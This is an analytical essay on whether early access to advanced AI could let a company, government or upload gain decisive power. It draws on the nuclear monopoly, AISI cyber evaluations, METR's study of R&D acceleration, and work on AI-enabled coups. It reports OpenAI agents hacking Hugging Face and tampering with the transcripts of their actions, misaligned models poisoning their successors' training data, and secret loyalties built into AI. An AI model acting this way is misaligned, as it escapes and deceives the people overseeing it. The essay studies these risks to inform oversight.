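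American leaders had little wish to conquer anyone either. They cut the armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to roughly 1.5 million in 1947. In 1946 they proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and offered to give up their bombs once it was working. The Soviet Union objected that it would have to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control, but the government did not make that threat. It is hard to say how much of this was restraint, because the government had 13 unassembled bombs and could not have threatened much more than it did.

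Espionage helped end the monopoly, but it did not give the Soviet Union a finished weapon. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. If so, espionage cut two or three years from a monopoly that would have lasted six or seven. The Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design in 1951, which supports his view that its scientists did not depend on the stolen design.

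The Americans did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last, and a leader who expects several more years has little reason to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

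The United States kept a large lead in nuclear weapons long after its monopoly ended. In 1955 it had about 2,400 and the Soviet Union had about 200. This lead did not let the United States dictate Soviet policy, because the much smaller Soviet arsenal could still do terrible damage to American allies.

An owner of advanced AI would avoid some of these delays. The Americans spent most of their monopoly making the bombs that were supposed to give them power, whereas software can run on every suitable computer its owner has within hours. Building any physical weapons that the AI designed would still cause a similar delay. Atomic bombs also do not help anybody design better ones, so having them did not help the Americans widen their technical lead. Their monopoly shows that a huge advantage can go unused, but it is much weaker evidence about an advantage that improves itself.

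### Models that only some people can use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive security work. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 million to the project.

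Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the partners used their early access to find and fix software bugs before any public release, and that monthly disclosures of serious vulnerabilities rose to more than 3.5 times the previous record. One model may not account for the whole increase, but the increase suggests that early access to an AI hacker can help defenders a lot within a few months.

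Anthropic let at least one rival, Google, use Mythos Preview, but using a model to repair software is very different from using it to train a competing model.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and other customers within days. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In testing, that model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

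So the owners' decisions, rather than the high prices Cortese expected, have made access scarce, and mostly for one dangerous ability. Customers who want help with ordinary programming or research can buy a model about as good as the restricted one quite soon after the restricted one is announced. The developer's own staff can use the restricted model before anyone else, for any purpose.

### Three weeks on a hacking test

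A sudden lead in hacking seemed the most likely way for an advantage of a few months to become decisive, so it matters how soon anyone matched Mythos Preview at breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this.

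AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

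Anthropic soon moved ahead again without releasing a new model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

| Model | When AISI reported it | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
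| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, a given model would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. A difference of three successes to two could easily be chance. The second simulated attack is better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was ahead, because that model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every earlier model had failed.

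A three-week lead was also worth little at the recent pace of progress. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. In February it estimated that the length of tasks a model can complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model three weeks ahead can manage tasks about 11% longer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend, so three weeks may have been worth more that spring, but probably not enough for one side to overwhelm the other.

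The simulated networks are easy targets because nobody defends them and the attacking model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, let alone the isolated network that a nuclear state uses to command its missiles. The tests therefore measure the gap between two companies without showing how close either was to a decisive weapon.

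Epoch AI mentions a sceptical argument that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and went on sale, and no catastrophe followed. The sceptics may be right, but the launch is weak evidence about what an unrestricted attacker could have done. The partners had already been repairing software for two weeks when GPT-5.5 launched, and a company can make the public version of a model refuse requests that a tester could make freely.

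### Seventeen leading models in 28 months

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which released model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Each led for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

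That is shorter than a large training run, which can take three months or more, so the next leader was usually already in training when the current one came out. Rivals seem to have caught up mostly through work already under way, and better protection against copying would not have stopped them. Open-weight models, which depend more on following others, have lagged about four months behind.

Seven weeks is also a small lead in absolute terms. If better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, as in the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, a company seven weeks ahead has software that trains models about 28% more efficiently than its rival's.

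The count tracks models rather than companies, so it makes the lead look less stable than it was. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98. OpenAI was therefore ahead for 194 days. Five of the six longest leads on Epoch AI's list belong to OpenAI models.

Some changes of leader are probably not real. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, and notes that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. In June 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the range of uncertainty around each score was more than ten points wide.

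The index also dates each model from its release, so it misses any period of private use. Suppose one company uses each new model internally for four months before release, while its rivals wait only one month. The first company could have the best model most of the time and still appear to swap places with the others every seven weeks. A company that stopped releasing its best models would seem to fall behind.

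By November the lead had changed hands again on a different measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just scored 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. At least three companies have led one index or the other since 2024, and so far none has built a lead that the others could not close.

### How much AI speeds up the companies that make it

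These companies have had early access to something like AI researchers, and their experience is the closest available test of whether a lead helps a company extend it. The result depends on what the companies measure.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also estimated that Claude directs 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). None of the work that Anthropic rated was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

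The effect on speed was much smaller. In August 2026, the same month as the 26% figure, Anthropic said in its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The rest of the work, such as deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and finding mistakes, may still limit the speed of research. AI systems also still fail at some of this work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

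A higher estimate came in November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR studied training runs, computing power and the results of unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR calculated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall range, which allowed for other sources of uncertainty, was 1.3 to 3 times. Growth in computing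 power did not explain the change, and METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development.

The two findings seem to conflict because they measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved in the same month without AI, while METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast they had improved a year before. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. The later estimate also includes two more months of better models.

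In informal polls in October, a few employees gave far higher figures, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They may have exaggerated, but even that figure could be consistent with METR's because of Amdahl's law. If AI made only half of the research process 12 times as fast, the whole process would go 1.8 times as fast.

METR's estimate may be too high. Its index relies on tasks with easily checked answers, where AI may improve faster than elsewhere, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The estimate could be too low for the coming months, however, if AI takes over more research tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

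Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would damage Anthropic commercially and might show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic evidently thinks it knows something about automating research that its competitors do not. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say by how much. By his account, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

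A twofold speedup with people still in charge is well short of Good's loop. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that the models' autonomous work could soon become more important.

The acceleration has not clearly given Anthropic a growing lead either. If only Anthropic had sped up to 1.9 times the old pace, it would gain about eleven months of progress at the old pace on its rivals in a year, and they would soon stop reaching the top of the rankings. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of Anthropic's released models until November. The most likely explanation is that Google and OpenAI have also sped up by using their own models in the same way, but no outside group has published a comparable study of either company.

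## Who would hold early access and what they could steer

The top AI model has changed every few weeks since 2024, so early access has not yet let any company dominate the others. But while a company has the best minds, its leaders choose what those minds work on, and some of those choices could matter long after rivals catch up.

### Pace and direction

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that if every process sped up tenfold together, the same events would happen sooner. But technology can speed up far more than people can. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took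 part in the negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

Pace can change the direction of events without anyone intending it, but people with early access can also change that direction on purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the order in which AI applications arrive is not inevitable, because it depends on which projects get funded inside the laboratories.

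Suppose that in month 4 a company has AI that can design new viruses, and that similar AI goes on general sale in month 12 whatever the company does. With this AI, new masks and virus detectors take one month to design, then seven months to make and install. If the company has its AI design them immediately and publishes the designs, the protection is ready in month 12. If it works on advertising software instead, nobody starts on the protection until month 12, and the public has none until month 20. The company's rivals catch up in month 12 either way, so it doesn't dominate anyone, but its choice decides whether the public spends eight months unprotected.

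The example depends on protection being slower to produce than the threat. Chan and colleagues see reason to expect this in biology, because viruses copy themselves and spread unaided, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. In computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly software, they think the two could keep pace.

The company also decides how much effort to put into safety. If it is three months ahead, it can spend three months testing its newest system before letting that system design a successor, and still be level with its rivals. A company with no lead would fall behind if it did the same.

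The design of the successor may have the most lasting effects of any choice. Designers could choose whether an AI adviser would help a politician pursue any selfish plan or refuse, and whether it would flatter its users or challenge them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think norms set early for the character of AI systems could carry over to much more capable ones, which will advise the people making the biggest decisions.

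Early users can also take a larger share of the gains. They could buy up rare minerals and good sites for power stations before others see their value, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or influence regulation in their favour. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such moves could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. Early users would need a large enough lead to fund these moves, but they wouldn't need military force.

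### One upload and its copies

A single upload, the holder in Cortese's story, has no colleagues who could refuse an order or warn the public. It could also edit its own mind. In the essay posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Cortese counts this as an advantage because changes to software are easy to reverse. But if an upload makes itself more ambitious, the more ambitious version decides whether to reverse the change. A saved copy of the original helps only if somebody else has the power to restore it. Choosing a trustworthy person to upload is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

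An upload with enough hardware could copy itself, and Carl Shulman thinks a group of these copies could be more united than any human organisation. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he uses "superorganism" for a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Self-sacrifice would be useful because it would let the group delete copies freely, whereas uploads that cared about their own survival would try to escape. The group could save an upload when it is rested and concentrating well, run a fresh copy from that saved state for each short job, and then delete the copy to free the hardware for the next one, so no copy gets tired or bored. Shulman thinks this could raise output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour or so. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep those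 that learned best and delete the rest.

Shulman argues that some people would accept these terms. He cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman acknowledges that the survey did not ask about deleting one copy while another carries on. Someone who believed that deletion was death might still accept it, as some soldiers accept death for their country. A few willing people would be enough, since each could be copied without limit.

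The same method could produce loyalty. Before making copies, the group could put an upload through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect the software that runs its mind. Every copy would then start with the loyalties of the version that passed. Shulman imagines billions of such copies staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. They could enforce a liberal constitution, a ban on dangerous weapons, or a permanent tyranny.

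Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a state that could destroy its enemy but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it as routine deletion and make new copies once it had replaced the hardware.

### When the copies diverge

Copies start out identical but have different experiences. At a speed-up factor of 50, each lives through almost a subjective year in a week of clock time, long enough to develop new opinions. To limit this, Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the saved state.

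Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each has a 1% chance per subjective month of turning against the group. After a month, about ten have turned, and they may have found one another. If the group resets every copy once a subjective day, which is 29 minutes of clock time at this speed, about ten still turn during the month, but each has at most a subjective day to act before it is reset. The resets do little to stop individual betrayals, but they make it very hard for a faction to form.

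Resetting suits guards and clerks better than researchers, because a copy that returns to its saved state forgets what it has learned. Shulman proposes saving a new version after the copy has learned what it needs for a job. But if that takes a subjective year, the copy could drift during that time, and every copy of the new version would inherit the change. The group can repeat the loyalty tests, but the new version may remember the earlier ones. These problems matter because early access is valuable mainly for research, so that is where the holder most needs resetting to work.

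Perfect similarity between copies is also dangerous. If the original would betray the group in a kind of crisis that nobody thought to test, all 1,000 copies might betray it together. The members of a human organisation are less united, but they are unlikely to all share the same weakness.

### If uploads build AI

In Cortese's story the upload's main task is to build an AGI. Bostrom calls the later change from uploads to AI a second transition, and it makes it harder to judge whether getting uploads first would make the world safer. *Superintelligence 27*, the part of Katja Grace's reading guide that covers Bostrom's chapter, summarises his reasoning.

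Bostrom sees some advantages in starting with uploads. We understand human minds better than we understand a new kind of AI, although that knowledge would be less useful once uploads began to modify themselves. Uploads might inherit human values, but a copy could be accurate enough to do paid work and still not preserve its original's character. Humans also often behave badly, so their values may not be a good model.

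Then the uploads, or somebody else, would build AI anyway. Bostrom thinks this second transition might be less abrupt, because the uploads would already be numerous and fast, and the new AI would not be so far ahead of them. Minds closer to the AI in ability should also find it easier to control. The leading upload project might extend its lead enough to develop AI with little interference from rivals. But humanity would have to survive two transitions. Bostrom concludes that uploads probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that their effect on the total risk is unclear.

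Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of uploads carries a 5% risk. Uploads then make the whole route safer only if they cut the risk from AI to below about 16%. If uploads carry a 15% risk, they have to cut the risk from AI to below 6%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but even a moderate risk from uploads would mean that they have to make AI much safer to be worth having first.

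Cortese's version of the second transition would lose most of these benefits because it has only one upload. Many fast uploads could watch a new AI and check one another's work, but a lone upload might spend thousands of subjective years on the design and still make a mistake that a second person would have noticed. People outside would have a week to check all of that work. An extended lead also helps only if the leader uses the extra time carefully, since it removes the rivals who might have stopped a careless leader.

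### Companies, governments and the minds themselves

Today, the people most likely to get early access are the leaders of AI companies. They still depend on their staff, who can refuse a task, resign or talk to a journalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers should form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that exceed agreed limits. They say the union would have to form soon, because researchers will lose most of their influence once AI does their jobs.

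A government has more legal power than any company but may be slower to use the best AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the strongest models sold to the public. If that continues, officials may have to supervise companies whose AI advisers are much better than their own. The timing of elections also matters, because if a century of technological progress took ten years, a president with a four-year term would hold office for 40 years' worth of it.

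The last possible holders are the digital minds themselves, if they do not share their owners' aims. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which have aims their developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of their successors. Suppose a company asks its best model to prepare the training data for the next one. If the model includes examples that pass on its own aims, and the new model behaves well in tests, the company will probably put the new model in charge of the following generation. The company would still pay for the chips and sign the contracts, but it would no longer control the direction of its AI development.

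The company might fail to notice, because people who stop doing the research lose the chance to spot problems and the skill to fix them. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, they also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions, which an investigator would check. The incident is also worrying for the theory of superorganisms, because the agents coordinated in large numbers, as Shulman expected of copies, but against their owner's instructions.

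### Exclusive access and seizures of power

Until now, anyone seizing a country by force has needed many helpers. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies.

They describe several ways a coup could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into systems they sell to the armed forces. Or a small group with exclusive access to superhuman ability in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design could use it to gradually gather enough power for a coup. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because outsiders without equally good AI may be unable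 to find them.

AI could help a plot more by replacing people than by out-thinking them, because each person the plot needs might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 95% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 agree is about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 77%. These figures are only illustrative, since real plotters choose their helpers carefully and real soldiers influence one another.

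Chan and colleagues similarly argue that people with privileged or secret access to the best systems could threaten existing institutions, for example through "targeted persuasion of key decision-makers". In the longer run, they expect that automating the main functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose consent a ruler needs. Secrecy makes the danger worse because a legislature cannot restrain an ability it does not know about.

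They also give reasons for doubt. AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI could help with safety research and with adapting institutions. Capabilities could spread to others, and improvements in fields where defenders have the advantage could make the world more stable.

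Slow factories would delay a group that needed new weapons, but not one that relied on persuasion or on hacking existing weapons. A narrow ability would still be dangerous if that ability were hacking. The spread of capabilities is the most convincing protection, because rivals have caught up quickly so far, but it would fail if the group kept its best system secret and acted within a few weeks.

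MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to come earlier than the danger from AI acting alone, because AI could take over a country more easily with help from people who already have some power. If those people succeeded, they would also control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to undo the takeover.

A small group plotting a coup would be taking a large risk. To avoid relying on people, the plotters would have to trust AI with the whole operation, and they could not ask many people to check it. An AI with its own aims could let them win and then keep the power for itself. An attempted coup could therefore make an AI takeover more likely.

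### Opportunities that close early

Some protections are possible only before anyone is clearly ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever of them reaches superintelligence first. While each side thinks it has an even chance, such a promise doesn't reduce the share either can expect on average, and it removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one side has a 95% chance of winning, it has little reason to promise half the benefits to the other.

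MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the winner keep its word is very hard, though they hope that AI will help, perhaps by monitoring or enforcing a treaty. The same reasoning applies within a country. Today almost everyone would support rules to stop a small group from taking complete control of the government, but the people most likely to form such a group will start to oppose those rules once they know they are in that position.

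Other protections, such as treaties, have to start early because they take years, and superintelligent advisers might not speed up negotiations much. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people may never agree that an intelligence explosion has begun if each step is small. They suggest choosing a sign in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. The sign would need a careful definition, since AI can do half of a company's tasks without making it anywhere near twice as fast.

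### Equal growth and joint inspection

Cortese's own answer in 2013 was what he called a distributed intelligence explosion, in which every mind could improve itself, but all at the same rate. This would stop a small lead from becoming enormous, but a mind that started ten times as capable as another would stay ten times as capable.

Somebody would also have to catch the minds that broke the rule. An enforcer that could inspect every computer and stop any fast improvement would need very good AI, and would have the concentrated power that Cortese wanted to prevent.

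Shulman's paper describes a possible way around this. Two states that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. The teams would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and could send only short public messages. Any inspector that found a violation could alert the world without the others' agreement. Regular resets would erase any military secrets the inspectors had seen. Each side would still have to believe that the program had no hidden flaws and that the other had no secret computers.

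### Earlier access for defenders and the public

A simpler measure is to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it let selected partners repair software with Mythos Preview. This works best in computer security, where a company can distribute a repair almost as soon as it finds the flaw. In biology, the head start would have to be long enough to make and install the protection. The model's owner also chooses the defenders, and large companies are easier to choose than small hospitals that run old software. Defenders who can use the model to attack as well as repair become another group with privileged access.

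Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have access too, early enough to detect, document and challenge unlawful uses of AI. A newspaper might use AI to search a ministry's contracts, or a defence lawyer might use it to check how an AI system had selected her client for arrest. They also propose that governments buy AI tools that help each branch check the others, and publish the instructions that official AI systems follow.

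Institutions with access to the same model can still have unequal power. If a ministry runs a million copies and a newspaper can afford ten, the ministry can produce decisions far faster than the newspaper can examine them. The newspaper does not need to keep up, because it could still expose a serious abuse with a single document. But it needs legal access to the records, which a better model cannot provide.

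### Evaluators inside the companies

The public cannot learn from any of this what a company does with its unreleased systems. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require independent testing of systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors permanently inside some companies. They compare the idea to the work of America's nuclear regulator and bank supervisors.

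In METR's study of Anthropic, such access let METR measure something that public benchmarks do not show, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public saw. An evaluator with a legal right to report to a regulator would depend less on the company's permission.

Evaluators also have to cope with the volume of output. A company that used all of OpenAI's estimated capacity could produce 10^13 tokens a day. A person reading five tokens a second for eight hours gets through 144,000, so reading everything would take about 70 million people. Evaluators would have to sample the output or have AI read it. If they used the company's own model, it might share the faults they were looking for, and Chan and colleagues say that reliable oversight by AI is still unsolved.

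Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to act on problems once they are found: making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They warn that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favourite. That company would then have the exclusive access that the government claimed to be preventing.

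### How widely to share

The case against spreading access is strongest for abilities that one person could use to kill many others. Suppose one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon. A thousand approved users would probably include no such person, but 100 million users would include about 100. A company can refuse dangerous requests from its customers, but not from people who have downloaded the model's weights.

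Spreading access can also speed up a race. If a careful leader publishes its weights, it gives its rivals a research staff as good as its own and loses the months it might have spent on testing. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that competition rewards whoever takes the most shortcuts, and that more careful competitors then lower their standards to keep up. They therefore see some value in a large lead, which could let the leader slow down during the most dangerous period without falling behind.

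That benefit requires the leader to be careful and stay careful. If a dozen people control the best minds, everyone else depends on their judgement and honesty, and on nobody stealing the system from them. Rivals who fear the outcome may also attack before the lead becomes decisive. And a small group is more likely to miss a mistake that outsiders would have found.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a middle option of giving many people superintelligent advice while withholding particular knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Companies can do this if they sell access to a model but keep the weights. This seems better than either extreme, because a voter or a judge can get good advice without being able to make a virus. But the restrictions apply only to customers. The company's leaders could still use the unrestricted model, so outsiders would also need to inspect how the company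 uses it internally.
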